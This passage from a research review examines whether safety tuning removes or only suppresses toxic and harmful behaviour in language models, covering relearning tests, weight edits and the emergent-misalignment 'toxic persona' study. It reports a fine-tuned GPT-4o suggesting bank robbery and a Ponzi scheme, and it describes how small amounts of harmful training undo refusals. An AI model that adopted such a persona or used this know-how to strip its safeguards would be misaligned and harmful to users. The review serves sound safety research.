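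The weights don't look erased either. REPO and DPO both left the key and value vectors almost parallel to their originals in the 2,000 neurons whose value vectors lie closest to the toxicity direction. Both methods changed how strongly these neurons fired, REPO much more than DPO. REPO also applies its erasure loss only at the last block, so a toxicity signal could survive halfway through the network if later layers remove it. "Erasure" describes the training objective at one point in the network, and the evidence that the model met it is mostly behavioural.

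The same paper's abstract states as an established finding that linear probing reveals harmful directions remaining in the representations of models tuned with DPO and similar methods. It gives no reference for this, and the paper uses its own linear probe to find the toxicity direction in the untuned model, not to test tuned models. Lee and colleagues also trained their probes on models before DPO. The claim is plausible, but the closest test, Wehner and Fritz's probing of Gemma, gave noisy results that don't establish it.

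### Editing a toxic subspace out of the weights

Value vectors that survive both DPO and REPO can be changed by hand. Uppaal and colleagues do this with ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which edits the weights once and involves no training. They start from the same activation differences that revealed GPT-2's swear-word directions. With $X^+$ and $X^-$ holding a layer's activations for the toxic and harmless texts, one row per text, they remove from the difference the component along $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, the average harmless activation:

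$$T = (X^+ - X^-)\left(I - \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}\boldsymbol{\mu}^\top}{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}\right)$$

Singular value decomposition of $T$ gives its main directions $\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2, \ldots$, and the edit deletes the first $k$ of them from every value vector in the layer:

$$\mathbf{v}_i^{\mathrm{edited}} = \mathbf{v}_i - \sum_{j=1}^{k}(\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i)\,\mathbf{u}_j$$

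Suppose a neuron's value vector has a component of 3 along a toxic direction and 4 at right angles to it. The edit reduces the 3 to 0 and leaves the 4 unchanged. The neuron fires as before, but its output no longer has a component along the toxic direction, however strongly it fires.

In GPT-2 medium, Uppaal and colleagues deleted two directions from each layer, starting at layer 11. With 500 pairs, the Detoxify score on the challenge prompts fell from 48.0 to 26.8 out of 100, and perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered the score to 36.4, with almost no change in perplexity. Without the step that protects the average activation, the score fell to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, which scores low on toxicity because it is incoherent.

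Unlike DPO, the edit does delete some of what produces toxic output, but only a limited part, and 56% of the toxicity remained. The edit doesn't change attention heads or the early layers, so toxic words can still reach the output by other routes.

The edit also can't stop the deleted components from growing back. One gradient step on toxic text changes a value vector by a multiple of the gradient at that layer, and that gradient can point along the deleted directions. Retraining on toxic text would still have to rebuild these components in thousands of neurons, which might take longer than undoing DPO. The main experiments don't include retraining an edited model, so it is an open question whether the edit slows relearning at all.

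Uppaal and colleagues also found that DPO's first gradient on the value matrices overlaps with the toxic subspace much more than a random matrix would, especially in later layers. So DPO starts by changing the weights in roughly the directions that ProFS deletes, but it stops after very small changes. The two methods may differ mostly in degree. If so, the longer a model was trained with DPO, the more slowly its toxicity would return in a relearning test.

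### Equal refusals after different pasts

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built pairs of models that behave alike but have different training histories. They studied harmful requests, not toxicity, using Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy of each model received only safety training, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The other copy was first trained on harmful answers to the same requests and then received the same safety training. Both stages used SFT, not preference tuning.

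On average, both copies then complied with at most 0.4% of 320 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Next, the researchers gave both copies the same harmful training and measured compliance every 200 examples. The last column is each copy's compliance rate minus its starting rate, which is $H_n$ with compliance in place of toxicity.

| Model | Harmful examples | Safety training only | Harmful training first | Difference between the rises |
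|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 6.7 points |
| 0.5B | 1,000 | 26.7% | 29.6% | 2.7 points |
| 4B | 200 | 32.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 points |
| 4B | 1,000 | 40.7% | 41.0% | 0.5 points |
| 7B | 200 | 43.3% | 47.3% | 4.1 points |
| 7B | 1,000 | 45.8% | 51.5% | 5.7 points |

Models that had been harmful before safety training lost that training faster when trained further, so some effect of their earlier behavior had remained beneath the refusals. The effect is clearest at 4B, where the three runs within each group gave similar results after 200 examples. It is much less certain at 7B, where compliance after 200 examples varied between runs by about twice the gap between the groups.

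The results for models without the extra harmful training are at least as important. At 4B, compliance in those models rose from 0.2% to 32.9% after 200 examples, which is 73% of the rise in the models that had previously trained on harmful answers. The share is also 73% at 0.5B, and it is 91% at 7B. Without this control, the whole rise would have seemed to come from the earlier harmful training, but most of it occurs without that training. The control models had the same pretraining on web text, which may have taught them a lot about complying with harmful requests, and the experiment measures only what 1,000 further examples add.

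The difference had disappeared in the 4B model by 800 examples. This is expected, because enough training teaches any model the behaviour, so both copies eventually learn it. Relearning tests are informative only with few training examples, and using a single number of examples that is too high could make suppression look like removal.

The safety training was also short. It took about 16 updates (1,000 examples in batches of 64), while the harmful training before it took 250 updates in batches of 4. It would be surprising if so few updates had undone the harmful training. A longer safety stage would show whether the trace of that training fades.

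Yang, Yan and colleagues also looked for the trace inside the models before any retraining. Their probe uses a fitted map called a Jacobian lens to translate the residual stream at a given layer into the 20 vocabulary words it most strongly suggests. A language model then labels which of these words name a harmful goal or a means to it, given the request. The copies with a harmful past produced more such words, averaged over the middle and later layers and four points in the answer. The gap was largest at 4B, at 0.106 words per list of 20 (about one extra word in every nine lists), and was about 0.07 at the other two sizes. The past also made the most difference to retraining after 200 examples at 4B, but three sizes are too few to establish a link.

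This small gap depends on the method used to measure it. In an ablation with a single training run, replacing the Jacobian lens with the simpler logit lens shrank the gap from 0.111 to −0.006 at 0.5B, from 0.121 to 0.052 at 4B and from 0.100 to 0.035 at 7B. Some of the gap could also come from differences in wording, because the two copies wrote their own refusals and the probe read the activations during those refusals. Human annotators confirmed that the words were relevant to the requests, but they didn't check the judgement that separates having a harmful goal from only recognizing a hazard.

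The result is weakest for abuse that targets people's identity, the category closest to toxicity. The gap was 0.055 at 0.5B, 0.029 at 4B and −0.093 at 7B, where the copy without the harmful past produced more hazard words. Even for SFT, the study offers little evidence that hidden traces of hateful language survive safety training.

### Models pretrained on filtered text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models trained on very little text about dangerous biology, though they did not study toxicity. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first removed documents flagged as relevant to biological threats, using either a keyword list alone or the list followed by a small classifier. The stricter filter dropped 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general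 knowledge but much worse on a public multiple-choice benchmark for the sensitive material.

The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text from the filtered domain, over nearly 10,000 updates. The filtered models remained substantially more resistant throughout than models that had learned the material in pretraining and then had it suppressed by circuit breaking. The suppressed models lost their protection much sooner, and they lost it quickly even when the further training used only ordinary Wikipedia text. Training on Wikipedia had no effect on the filtered models. If suppression differs from real absence, a relearning test should show this pattern of fast recovery in suppressed models and slow learning in filtered ones.

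The pattern seems not to hold for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that knowledge and propensities differ. Facts about biology are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model that missed them has to learn each one. Being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and a model may learn to do either from almost any starting point.

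If this is right, relearning tests are weak evidence about whether DPO removed toxicity, because toxicity would rise similarly after ten toxic examples whether DPO had suppressed it or removed it. The evidence is limited, because the filtered models had also gone through safety training and the comparison covers harmful behaviour in general. Nobody has yet reported running the same ten-example test on both a filtered GPT-2 and an ordinary one.

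### More toxic pretraining can make detoxification easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining. They trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that is not specifically about toxicity. They scored the models with Perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from each of two sets. One set, ToxiGen, consists of text about 13 demographic groups.

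| Share of 4chan text in pretraining | RealToxicityPrompts, base model | After DPO | ToxiGen, base model | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2 | 29.7 | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| 10% | 46.1 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 27.5 |

DPO hardly changed the model trained without 4chan posts, but it cut the toxicity of the model trained with them by more than two thirds on the first set, to well below that of the model trained without them. This advantage grew until 4chan posts made up about 10% or 15% of the training data, then shrank. Supervised fine-tuning showed a much weaker version of the same pattern.

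Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how well the model represents toxicity. When a network has more features to represent than it has dimensions, it must let some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other,

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\neq i}|\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j|$$

where each $\mathbf{v}$ is a feature's direction scaled to length 1. In a toy transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream and 12 features, a feature that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as it became more common. A toxicity direction that overlaps less with everything else should be easier to turn down without damage. In the OLMo models, linear probes on attention heads detected toxicity slightly better after 25% 4chan data, by about one percentage point on average, with most of the gain in a minority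 of heads that became notably accurate.

Filtering the pretraining data doesn't produce a model that lacks toxicity, since the model trained only on C4 still scored 31.2 when given provoking prompts. A relearning test that used it as a control would therefore compare two models that can both produce abusive text. The result also suggests that general preference tuning depends on an existing representation of toxicity, which fits Waldis and colleagues' finding about models that encode toxicity strongly. If so, DPO would put little pressure on the model to remove that representation.

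The heavily exposed model may become the least toxic by suppressing a well-developed ability. If so, it should also recover that ability fastest under further training, which would be a drawback of the exposure. If it recovered no faster than the clean model, the argument for deliberately including toxic text would be much stronger. Li, Chen and colleagues don't report a relearning test in their main experiments. Their models would allow the best available version of this missing control, because the models have matched data, two random seeds for each mixture and known amounts of toxic text.

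### A toxic persona that narrow training brings back

Toxic examples can teach a model toxicity, so a return of toxicity is stronger evidence that it persisted when the further training contains no such examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a case of this in GPT-4o, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 questions about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance, with wrong answers, and it then behaved badly on unrelated questions. After training on bad car advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Earlier researchers had found the same effect with insecure code and called it emergent misalignment.

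To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million directions. They then ran 44 test questions through the original and fine-tuned models and ranked the directions by how much more active they were in the fine-tuned one. Of the 1,000 directions with the largest increases, they kept the ten that most affected behaviour when added to or subtracted from the activations.

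One direction, which the researchers call the toxic persona, controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The researchers limited the strength of this steering so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. The direction was active in every badly behaved model they examined, and it sometimes became more active before tests of the model's answers detected a problem.

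The wrong answers about cars don't mention robbing banks, so fine-tuning on them can't have taught GPT-4o to suggest it. The model must have learned what such a character would say earlier, most likely in pretraining, and its later training as an assistant hadn't removed it. This is good evidence that the representation of a malicious character persisted through assistant training and could still drive the model's output.

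The malicious character's appearance after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that safety training had been holding it back. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had been trained to answer every request, with no training to refuse harmful ones. Before the fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, all in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it behaved about as badly as the safety-trained version. If safety training had been the barrier, the helpful-only model should have shown the malicious character from the start, or at least developed it more easily. A helpful-only model did develop it more easily, but only in a separate experiment that used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. The assistant training that both versions share, or the way a language model settles on one character out of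 many, could normally keep the malicious character from appearing.

The persona also differs somewhat from the toxicity that Perspective measures. The researchers counted answers as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and a polite answer can do any of these.

Good behaviour returned just as quickly. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that had become misaligned through insecure code on about 200 harmless examples, the misalignment disappeared. By the reasoning behind relearning tests, the bad fine-tuning had suppressed the assistant's normal behaviour without removing it, just as preference tuning is said to suppress toxic behaviour. A language model can evidently retain both kinds of behaviour, and a few hundred training examples can determine which one it shows.
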